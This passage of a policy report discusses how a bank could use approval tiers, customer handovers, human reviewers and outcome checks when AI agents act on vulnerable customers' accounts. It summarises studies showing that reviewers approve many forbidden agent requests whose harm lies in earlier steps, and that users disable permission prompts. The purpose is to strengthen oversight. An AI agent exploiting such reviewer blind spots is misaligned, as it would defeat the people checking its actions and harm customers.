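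Steps like these also protect vulnerable customers without relying on a flag. Customers can benefit without disclosing an illness, and they don't get slower service because they are ill.

The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) comes close to this position. The panel, a statutory body that represents consumers' interests to the FCA, wants firms to design products for everyone likely to use them, "not just for a median customer". It warns that the harm from narrow design often goes unnoticed until it shows up in data on poor outcomes. The consumer group Which? (2026) supports "positive friction", pauses that allow more security checks and give customers a chance to reconsider.

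Making an action safe for everyone can still involve a person. One firm in the FCA's review requires staff to call any customer whose savings withdrawal would reduce their interest rate, whether or not the customer has a flag. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* also focuses on the task. The charity wants the FCA to set out where firms must not use AI, and where they must follow particular standards or processes, such as in decisions on creditworthiness.

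TheCityUK, which represents banks, partly agrees. It wants human review to complement other controls, including fixed rules built into the software, and not to replace them. But it also warns that if regulated services are full of warnings and compulsory screens, customers may switch to unregulated AI tools that are easier to use and offer less protection.

If the agent asked one extra question before each of the 200,000 actions and each answer took 20 seconds, customers would spend about 1,100 hours a week answering. Asking only before the 20,000 actions that could hurt someone would reduce that to about 110 hours. Customers would also be more likely to read a question they seldom see.

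A more serious objection is that a safeguard that suits most customers can fail others or even endanger them. A letter confirming each change is sensible for most people, but it could put a customer at risk if an abusive partner opens her post. An on-screen warning doesn't help a customer who can't see the screen. The bank therefore still needs some information about individual customers.

### Matching a recorded need to the action

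Under this policy, the bank lists, for each type of need, the actions that could hurt a customer who has it. When the agent proposes an action, software checks whether the customer's record contains a matching need. If it doesn't, the action goes ahead under the normal rules. If it does, the software changes the action, or sends it to a person when the record leaves a question that requires judgment.

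| On the customer's record | Action it makes riskier | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep paper statements" | Switch to digital statements | Refuses the switch; no review needed |
| "Husband used to handle the bills" | Cancel a home insurance direct debit | Holds the request until a reviewer has spoken to the customer |
| "Nothing left before payday" | Cut an overdraft limit by £300 | Asks a reviewer to decide whether the cut should go ahead |
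| "Can't use the phone" | Block an account on suspicion of fraud | Blocks it at once and opens a text chat with a reviewer |

The strongest argument for this policy is that it uses human reviewers only where their judgement could change the result. A customer who needs large print can still get a refund or move her savings without delay. She also has good reason to tell the bank about her need, because it will use the information to help her.

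The Consumer Panel's advice on vulnerability also supports this: "The focus should be on the challenges consumers face, not the cause." The FCA has also praised firms whose "tell-us-once" systems apply a customer's adjustments consistently in later dealings, according to Financial Institutions News. Its July 2026 examples include an appliance insurer that lent mini fridges to customers who needed them for medication.

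Human review is most useful when similar cases need different responses. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) describes a firm that sold high-risk products, compared customers' net deposits with their declared income, and individually reviewed everyone above a threshold. The firm closed the accounts of customers who were borrowing to trade, checked on the welfare of some who made frequent deposits, and looked further into cases where the wider circumstances suggested less risk. An automatic rule would probably have treated all these customers the same.

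Many firms may not be ready to match customers' needs to actions. In the FCA's July 2026 review of 38 firms, some answered a question about adapting products for vulnerable customers by describing how they identified those customers. One emphasised its "vulnerable customer flags", and another explained how it identified vulnerabilities and referred customers, with their consent, to outside organisations. The FCA called these steps encouraging but told firms to consider how they could meet the needs they found. It didn't report how many firms gave such answers, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is among banks.

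If the bank has only yes-or-no flags, it can still limit reviews to the tenth of actions that could hurt someone, which would take five reviewers. Recording customers' specific needs should reduce reviews further, because a note about paper statements would no longer trigger a review of an overdraft cut.

If staff spent ten minutes replacing each of the bank's 80,000 flags with a record of the customer's specific need, the work would take eight people most of a year. Asking customers the next time they get in touch would take less staff time, but the bank would then update the records of customers who seldom contact it last.

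This policy's main weakness is still that it does nothing for customers whose needs the bank doesn't know about. Of the 20,000 actions a week that could hurt someone, about 8,800 involve a customer with a characteristic of vulnerability and no flag. The policy also misses harm from combinations that aren't on the list, such as the gambler's delayed rent, until a complaint or a sample check reveals them.

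### Letting the conversation trigger a handover

A customer's messages can contain information that isn't on the record. *Scaling customer-facing AI* (2025), by PwC, which advises firms on AI, recommends explicit triggers that automatically send a customer to a person when an AI channel is unlikely to meet their needs. Its examples are low confidence, emotional stress and indicators of vulnerability.

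At the illustrative bank, software would read each message before the agent acted on it. If a customer wrote, "I don't know what this payment is, my husband did all this before he died," the software would pause the cancellation she had asked for and send it, with the conversation, to a trained member of staff, who would reply in the same chat. Her other payments would continue.

This can help customers who have no vulnerability flag, and it uses information that is only seconds old. It also gives the customer somebody to talk to, unlike an approval check the customer doesn't see.

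The FCA's examples include a firm whose chatbot looks for keywords that may indicate vulnerability and sends those cases to the right team as a priority. Over six months, the firm's average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average resolution time from four days to under three hours. These figures cover customer support in general, and the firm had only just introduced in-app chat, so they don't show how well the chatbot recognised vulnerability.

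Stevens gives a better idea of what a handover can do for a customer. In a test by the charity Money and Mental Health, a researcher told a bank's chatbot about a mental health problem that was affecting their spending. Within about a minute, the chatbot passed the conversation to a member of staff. When the researcher was uncomfortable using the phone, the adviser transferred the chat directly to a specialist team. The specialist asked about the immediate financial risk and suggested ways to control spending. The researcher never had to repeat their story. The charity tested only one bank, which it had worked with for years, so the result doesn't show how handovers normally go. Stevens also says that contact centres have used keyword recognition and similar techniques for well over a decade, so a bank doesn't need an advanced AI system to start.

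Vulnerability flags can raise false alarms and miss real signs. A rule that looks for the word "died" would flag "my phone died" but miss a bereaved customer who writes "he always saw to that". The consumer group Which? supports AI detection as an addition to staff, but considers the technology unproven on a mass scale and warns about cultural bias and about staff who stop using their own judgement. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles complaints between customers and financial firms, warns that rigid automated sorting could filter out people whose vulnerability is complex or unusual. It wants customers to be able to ask for human review. A visible "talk to a person" button would help those whose messages don't trigger a flag.

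A customer who mentions depression in passing may not want to discuss it with a stranger. In most cases the agent can offer a handover to a member of staff, which the customer can refuse. The bank should insist only when it has a stronger reason, such as signs of fraud or doubt about whether the customer understands the decision.

A handover usually takes longer than a review because staff have to talk to the customer. If 40,000 of the bank's weekly actions take place during a conversation and 5% of them trigger a 20-minute handover, the bank would need about 19 people to handle them. It would recover some of the staffing cost if the conversations prevented complaints.

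The other 160,000 actions would have no trigger because they happen when the customer isn't talking to the agent. Customers who never use chat get no protection either. Citizens Advice counts 1.6 million UK adults without a phone, tablet or laptop, and Money and Mental Health (2026) stresses how important face-to-face support is for people with mental health problems.

### How the four policies handle two actions

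A widow sees a direct debit to a company she doesn't recognise and asks the agent to cancel it. The payment covers the home insurance that her husband arranged. The agent would be following her instruction correctly, so a check for software errors would find nothing wrong.

The bank's agents cancel 200 of these direct debits a week. Suppose ten of the customers don't realise they will lose their cover. Three of the ten have a vulnerability flag, two of those three have a note that explains the risk, and five of the ten write something in the chat that would trigger a handover.

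The bank itself starts the switch from paper to digital statements, usually without a conversation with the customer. Of the 4,000 customers it switches each week, 200 need paper, and 60 of those have a vulnerability flag. Suppose the records of 40 of those 60 include "keep paper statements".

| Policy | Insurance: cases staff handle | Insurance: customers it could protect, out of 10 | Statements: cases staff handle | Statements: customers it could protect, out of 200 |
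|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action for flagged customers | 16 | 3 | 320 | 60 |
| Make the action safe for everyone | 0, or 200 if staff approve each one | Up to 10 | 0 | Up to 200 |
| Match a recorded need to the action | 4 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Let the conversation trigger a handover | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that reviewers notice every problem put in front of them, which real reviewers do not.

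For the insurance cancellation, the agent could tell all 200 customers what the payment covers and ask them to confirm. Some would still tap "yes" without understanding. Because the possible harm is severe and waiting another day does little damage, the bank can also have a person approve all 200. At six minutes each, the reviews would take 20 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Flags would then not affect which cases are reviewed, though the reviewer could use the note about the widow's husband to decide what to ask her.

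At six minutes each, having staff approve all 4,000 statement switches would take 400 hours a week, or more than 11 reviewers, so a safer default makes more sense. The agent could keep sending paper until the customer has opened a digital statement and confirmed they can manage without paper. The bank would save less on printing, because each customer who never replies would cost it £12 a year at £1 a statement. A review would cost only about £2 at £20 an hour, but a reviewer can't tell from an empty record whether a customer needs paper and would have to contact them anyway.

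Matching actions to customers' recorded needs protects the fewest customers on the insurance cancellation, and on statements it protects fewer than reviewing everyone with a flag. It is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort and applies a preference the customer has already stated. For example, if "keep paper statements" is on the record, the agent doesn't need to ask again.

### Which policy the evidence favours

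The illustrative bank should first consider what harm the action could cause. If it could seriously harm almost anyone, every customer should get the same safeguard or review. If the harm depends on a particular need, the agent should follow any instruction on the customer's record, and a person should decide only when the record raises a question that the software can't settle. If a customer shows signs of difficulty during a conversation, the bank should quickly offer them a person to talk to. It should not delay a £25 refund because of a flag that gives no detail beyond "vulnerable".

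None of these surveys or examples compares the four policies, so the choice between them depends partly on the illustrative bank's numbers. The flags' low recall matters most, because the more vulnerable customers a bank misses, the stronger the case for safeguards that don't need a flag.

Several conditions would change the answer:

- **The records contain only yes-or-no flags.** The bank can send flagged customers' riskier actions to its five reviewers until it has recorded specific needs. This would be a temporary measure, since most of those reviews would concern customers whose need has nothing to do with the action.
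- **The agent is new.** In a pilot with 5,000 customers, agents would take about 1,000 actions a week, and three people could review all of them. That would also reveal harmful combinations that the bank had not thought of.
- **The firm is small.** A wealth manager with 300 clients may know each of them well enough to review every action. The FCA accepts that firms' approaches will vary with their size, business model and customers.
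- **The customer asks for review.** Someone with early dementia may want a person to check every payment she makes. The bank can then review all of them because she has chosen it, and it should let her change her mind.
- **Nobody can answer quickly.** If the queue is closed all weekend, holding a payment may hurt a customer more than letting it through. The bank should then rely on safeguards within the action, and have a person review it afterwards.

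## How to run the human review and check that it protects customers

A reviewer can protect a customer only if they can see how the action would affect her, have time to think about it and are free to choose something better. Even then, reviewers miss a lot, so the illustrative bank also has to check what happened to customers afterwards, including those affected by actions nobody reviewed.

### One overdraft cut, step by step

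Suppose a customer's husband died five weeks ago. His wages used to arrive in the account she now uses alone. When they stop, the agent proposes cutting her overdraft limit from £800 to £500. She is £420 overdrawn, and £310 of bills will leave the account before her own wages arrive on Friday. Her present limit would cover the bills with £70 to spare, but the lower limit would leave her £230 short.

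The reviewer needs to see all of this on one screen:

- the exact change, copied from the request to the bank's system and not from the agent's description of it
- the policy the agent applied, and the income figures it used
- the effect in one sentence, such as "£230 of the bills due by Friday would go unpaid"
- the note on her record, with its date and source: "Husband died last month. He handled the bills. She told us by phone."
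- whatever else agents have done to her account in the past 30 days

The reviewer then has to find out why her income fell, whether it will stay low, and whether a smaller or later cut would do. The records don't show whether a life insurance payment is on its way, so somebody may have to ask her. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Supporting customers in vulnerable situations* advises firms handling complaints to ask customers how events have affected them and to avoid making assumptions. That advice suits this review too, because a reviewer who assumes that a widow can't cope with money may take away an overdraft she is managing well.

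Besides approving or refusing the cut, the reviewer should be able to postpone it, make it smaller, or pass the case to staff who specialise in bereavement, as some banks in the FCA's review already do. Leaving the limit alone could also harm the customer, because she could borrow another £300 that she may struggle to repay. Here the reviewer might postpone the cut for three months and offer help with the bills.

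Two working days is a reasonable time limit, since her overdraft keeps working while she waits. If nobody decides in time, the request should expire and the limit should stay at £800. A manager gets an alert, and the agent can try again only with fresh figures. (A fraud block needs the opposite default, because doing nothing may help a thief.)

The bank records what the screen showed, what the reviewer decided and why, how long the review took, and whether anyone spoke to the customer. A month later, software adds whether any of her bill payments bounced. Without that last entry, the bank would know that a review took place but not whether it helped her. Mills says it is not enough to say a person is "in the loop", and firms must also be clear about when that person can step in and how they escalate a problem.

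Reviewing the 1,500 overdraft cuts a week would take 150 hours at six minutes each. If one case in ten also needs a 20-minute call, the total rises to 200 hours, which would require about six full-time reviewers.

### Why reviewers approve things they should stop

Recent studies support Mills's warning about reviewers who are overloaded, poorly informed or too trusting of the AI, although none tested bank staff.

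*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on how the amount of information reviewers see affects their decisions. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file that it had earlier filled with raw invoices. The request looked harmless unless the reviewer knew about that earlier step. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information.

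| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

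Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the exact details of the action, the user's instructions and the history. The sentence about the effect may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference could have been anything from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Adding the sentence takes little effort, and reviewers decided slightly faster with it, so the bank has little reason to leave it out.

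Even the best-informed group approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. The effect statement also made no difference when the problem depended on several earlier steps, with 7 bad approvals out of 30 whether or not reviewers saw it. A bank could have this problem if its agent miscounted the widow's income early on and every later step followed correctly from the wrong figure. Half the requests in this experiment were bad. Bank reviewers would see a far smaller share, which probably makes bad requests harder to notice.

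Reviewers who have too little time can miss serious defects. Staff at a Los Angeles court spend about four minutes checking each debt case in which the person sued has not responded, although they have over a dozen requirements to verify. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited a random sample of 92 requests for judgment. The court had rejected none of them, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment.

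The same researchers then trained 66 law students and gave them a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Without AI help, the students rejected 73% of the seriously defective cases. The contrast with the court is striking, although there were only 11 such cases and people in an experiment know that someone is checking their work.

Some of the students also had recommendations from an AI system, each with quotations from the case file. They judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly than the unaided students, a relative gain of 6.0%, and were 25.9% faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have caught, but they noticed most of the system's mistakes. So AI advice can improve a review if the reviewer can quickly check it against the evidence. But *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI output, found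 that it is difficult to give those people useful help once they have seen the answer of a system that is usually right. The bank could have reviewers note their own view of a case before they see the agent's reasons.

Programmers have used agents for longer than most bank staff, and their experience shows that repeated requests for approval can weaken review. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. Some did so to avoid hundreds of prompts a session.

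A bank can't stop reviewers clicking "approve" without reading, even if it forbids them to switch off the prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited, so each routine case they review leaves less for a dangerous one. Reviewers in that study also agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky (kappa 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The bank could have two reviewers separately assess one case in 20. If they often disagree about overdraft cuts for bereaved customers, the guidance they follow is probably too vague.

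### When another response works better

A **call back** lets a reviewer learn things from the customer that the records don't show. *Look before you leap*, from CCTA, a trade body for lenders, argues that AI can spot warning signs but judging vulnerability takes a person who listens and asks questions. A call takes about three times as long as a review, and a customer may reasonably distrust it, since fraudsters also claim to be ringing from the bank. She should be able to hang up and ring the number on her card.

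A **second confirmation** costs almost nothing. It suits instructions the customer gave, such as cancelling an insurance payment, as long as the message explains what she will lose. It doesn't help with the overdraft cut, because she never asked for it, and it won't stop a customer who is being pressured by somebody in the room.

A **pause** means the bank waits before it acts. Thirty days' notice of an overdraft cut would let the widow's next wages arrive and give her time to object. The FCA has tested time delays, tick boxes and a requirement to declare evidence as ways to make people stop and reflect in high-risk investing. A pause protects only customers who hear about it and can do something in the meantime, so notifying the widow through an app she never opens would only postpone the harm.

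A **trusted contact** is someone the customer has named for the bank to approach if it is worried about her. This can help when a confused customer wants to send £12,000 to a stranger. It is little help in the overdraft case, and the widow's trusted contact may well have been her husband, so the bank should ask her to name someone else. A trusted contact cannot approve payments without separate legal authority, and may be the person taking the money.

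The best answer for the widow combines several of these. The reviewer rings her, learns that a pension payment is due in January, and postpones the cut until then.

### Whether customers end up better off

The bank first has to define a good result. After an overdraft cut, that could mean the customer pays her essential bills for the next 60 days and doesn't build up debt she can't repay. Most of the 29 firms whose monitoring the FCA examined could not show that they tracked results effectively for vulnerable customers. They often measured call length or whether staff had followed the process, neither of which shows what happened to the customer. In a wider survey, 79% of firms frequently used complaints data, but only 49% used feedback directly from vulnerable customers.

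With a definition in place, the bank can compare customers who have characteristics of vulnerability with those who don't. Its flags make this harder than it looks. Suppose that after an overdraft cut, 10% of customers with a characteristic miss a bill, against 2% of the others. A quarter of the flagged customers have no characteristic, and nearly half of the unflagged ones do, so the two groups are mixed:

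flagged customers who miss a bill = 75% × 10% + 25% × 2% = 8.0%

unflagged customers who miss a bill = 48% × 10% + 52% × 2% = about 5.8%

A true gap of 8 points appears as about 2, which a manager could easily dismiss. The bank will get a more accurate comparison from the customers it interviewed to audit its flags, because it knows their actual circumstances.

Comparing reviewed actions with unreviewed ones is also misleading, because the bank sends its riskiest actions to review. Those actions could harm customers more often even if every reviewer did an excellent job. For a fairer comparison, the bank can randomly choose which actions a person reviews among those close to the threshold, which it would be content to automate. If 40 of 2,000 reviewed actions in this group hurt the customer and 60 of 2,000 unreviewed ones do, the review probably helps, though the difference is only just statistically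 significant.

Waiting for review can itself harm customers, so the bank should time each case from the agent's proposal to when the customer gets a result. Suppose 95 out of 100 requests take 20 minutes and five take three days. The median is 20 minutes and the average is about four hours, but neither figure shows that five customers waited three days. The bank should report the slowest cases separately and compare them by customer group. In the FCA's consumer research, 16% of vulnerable customers reported a slow response to an enquiry, compared with 11% of others. If most requests in the review queue come from flagged customers, review would widen that gap.

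**How often reviewers change the action.** This rate doesn't show how many bad actions reviewers miss. If they change 75 of the 1,500 overdraft cuts in a week, or 5%, they may have caught every bad cut or missed most of them. The Los Angeles court's rejection rate of zero could have looked like proof that the paperwork was in order.

The bank can estimate how many bad cuts reviewers miss by planting test cases. It could take 50 old cuts that experienced staff agree were wrong, disguise them, mix them into the queue, and block them from reaching real accounts. If reviewers stop 30 of the 50, they catch about 60% of bad cuts. If a second look shows that 60 of the 75 changes reviewers made that week were right, there were probably about 100 bad cuts (60 ÷ 0.6), and about 40 got through. This estimate is rough because planted cases may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but the bank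 can't get one from the change rate alone.

### The lender that declined customers with mobility needs

The FCA and ICO describe a lender that asked credit applicants about their support needs as part of the application. When it later compared the answers with its rejections, it found that its system was automatically declining customers with extra mobility needs at a high rate.

It traced the high rejection rate to an automated policy that turned these applicants down if benefits were their main income, and reviewed the policy so that they would get fair outcomes in future. The regulators don't report how many people the policy had turned down or what replaced it.

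Checking decisions one at a time could easily have missed this fault, because each rejection followed the policy.

The bank should also compare the groups' overall rejection rates before asking what explains any difference. Suppose a rule declines everyone who lives mainly on benefits and 10% of everyone else. If 30% of applicants with mobility needs live mainly on benefits, the bank declines 37% of them. If only 5% of other applicants do, it declines 14.5% of those. An analyst who controlled for source of income would find identical rejection rates in both groups and might report no problem, even though the income rule caused the difference.

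### What firms must count from January 2027

UK financial firms will soon have to report how many of their complaints involve vulnerable customers. The FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025), also known as PS25/19, requires them to count two things:

- complaints from customers whom the firm has identified as vulnerable, even if the vulnerability has nothing to do with the complaint
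- complaints that relate to the firm's failure to consider or respond to a customer's vulnerability

Firms report four figures, the number opened and the number closed for each. The FCA's *Complaints Reporting Instrument 2026* (2026) added all four to the general requirements and takes effect on 31 December 2026. The first reporting period runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027, and firms submit their figures from 1 July. They will use form COM001, which replaces five older returns, according to the FCA's *Reporting complaints*. The FCA will use the vulnerability figures to monitor firms and will not publish them.

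The policy statement gives the first three examples below, and the fourth applies the same test to the illustrative bank.

| Complaint | Counts as from a vulnerable customer? | Counts as a failure to respond? |
|---|---|---|
| The online portal is hard to navigate; the customer had disclosed a hearing impairment | Yes | No |
| The firm's language is too complex; the customer had disclosed early-stage dementia | Yes | Yes |
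| Leaving a product took too long; the customer was in financial hardship when buying it, but is not now | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent cut a widow's overdraft despite a note about her bereavement | Yes | Yes |

The FCA's complaint figures cover customers whom a firm's software has flagged as vulnerable, as well as those who told the firm themselves. The figures therefore depend heavily on how many customers a firm flags. If 2% of the illustrative bank's 80,000 flagged customers complain in six months, it reports 1,600 complaints. If it improves its records and flags 160,000 customers, it might report 3,200 without treating anyone worse. A bank that flags hardly anyone would seem to have almost no problem. For its own use, the bank should divide the complaints by the number of flagged customers.

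The number of complaints about a failure to respond is the more useful figure for judging approval tiers, because these complaints point to something the bank or its agent overlooked. The four figures don't separate an agent's actions from staff actions, so the bank should add its own label to each complaint that involves an agent.

### Finding harm among the automatic actions

Some harmed customers never complain, and reviewers can't catch problems in actions they don't see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers and on how competent the reviewers are. The bank therefore needs to check some of the actions that its tiers allow without human approval.

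The illustrative bank holds 1,700 overdraft cuts and insurance cancellations for approval each week, which leaves about 198,000 actions that take effect without it. Suppose 0.5% of these, or 990, harm the customer. That is more than the agent's error rate of one in 500, because an action can follow the bank's policy and still hurt someone. If staff check 400 actions at random:

expected number of harmful actions found = 400 × 0.005 = 2

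chance of finding none = 0.995⁴⁰⁰ = about 13%

In about one week in seven, the bank would find nothing wrong even though 990 customers were harmed. Checking 600 actions would raise its chance of finding at least one case to 95%, but the bank could seldom identify a cause from one or two cases.

The bank will learn more from the same 400 checks if it focuses them where harm is more likely. It already knows which types of action could hurt someone. Software can also search all 198,000 actions for signs of trouble in the two weeks after each one, such as a refused payment, a call from a worried customer or a member of staff reversing the action. Mills expects AI to let firms monitor activity continuously in this way instead of relying only on manual samples. Many firms may need to improve their monitoring, since Tuahene reports that some in the FCA's July review did not use their data to trigger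 targeted checks when problems emerged.

| Group of automatic actions | Actions a week | Harmful | Share harmful | Checked | Expected to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could hurt someone, with a sign of trouble | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 150 | 45 |
| Could hurt someone, no sign of trouble | 16,000 | 210 | 1.3% | 150 | 2 |
| All others | 180,000 | 180 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 |
| Total | 198,000 | 990 | 0.5% | 400 | 47 |

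The bank now expects to find 47 harmful actions instead of two, enough to see whether they have a common cause. It must not report 12% (47 of 400) as the harmful share of all its automatic actions, because it deliberately chose the actions most likely to be harmful. To estimate the overall rate, it multiplies the harmful share found in each group by that group's share of all automatic actions and adds up the results.

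Some of the 400 checks should go to actions with no sign of trouble, because some harm doesn't show up in the bank's records. A customer who can't go online and has stopped getting paper statements may not ring the bank, and her payments may all go through. For the same reason, the checker should contact the customer as well as reread the record.

The 100 random checks on the largest group will usually find no harm, but this is weak evidence that there is none. The rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, which for 180,000 customers is 5,400 a week. If the bank combines the checks over 12 weeks and still finds no harm, it could put the rate below about 0.25%, provided that the agent and its instructions had not changed in that time.

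The FCA found that firms were often unclear about when a poor result should lead to action, so the bank should decide which results will trigger action before it sees the figures. For example, if more than 2% of any type of automatic action proves harmful, the bank could require a person to approve every action of that type until it has fixed the cause. If the planted cases show that reviewers are missing most of the bad overdraft cuts, the bank would do better to give every customer notice of a cut, or to stop the agent from proposing cuts that would leave essential bills unpaid. Adding more reviewers of the same kind won't help much.
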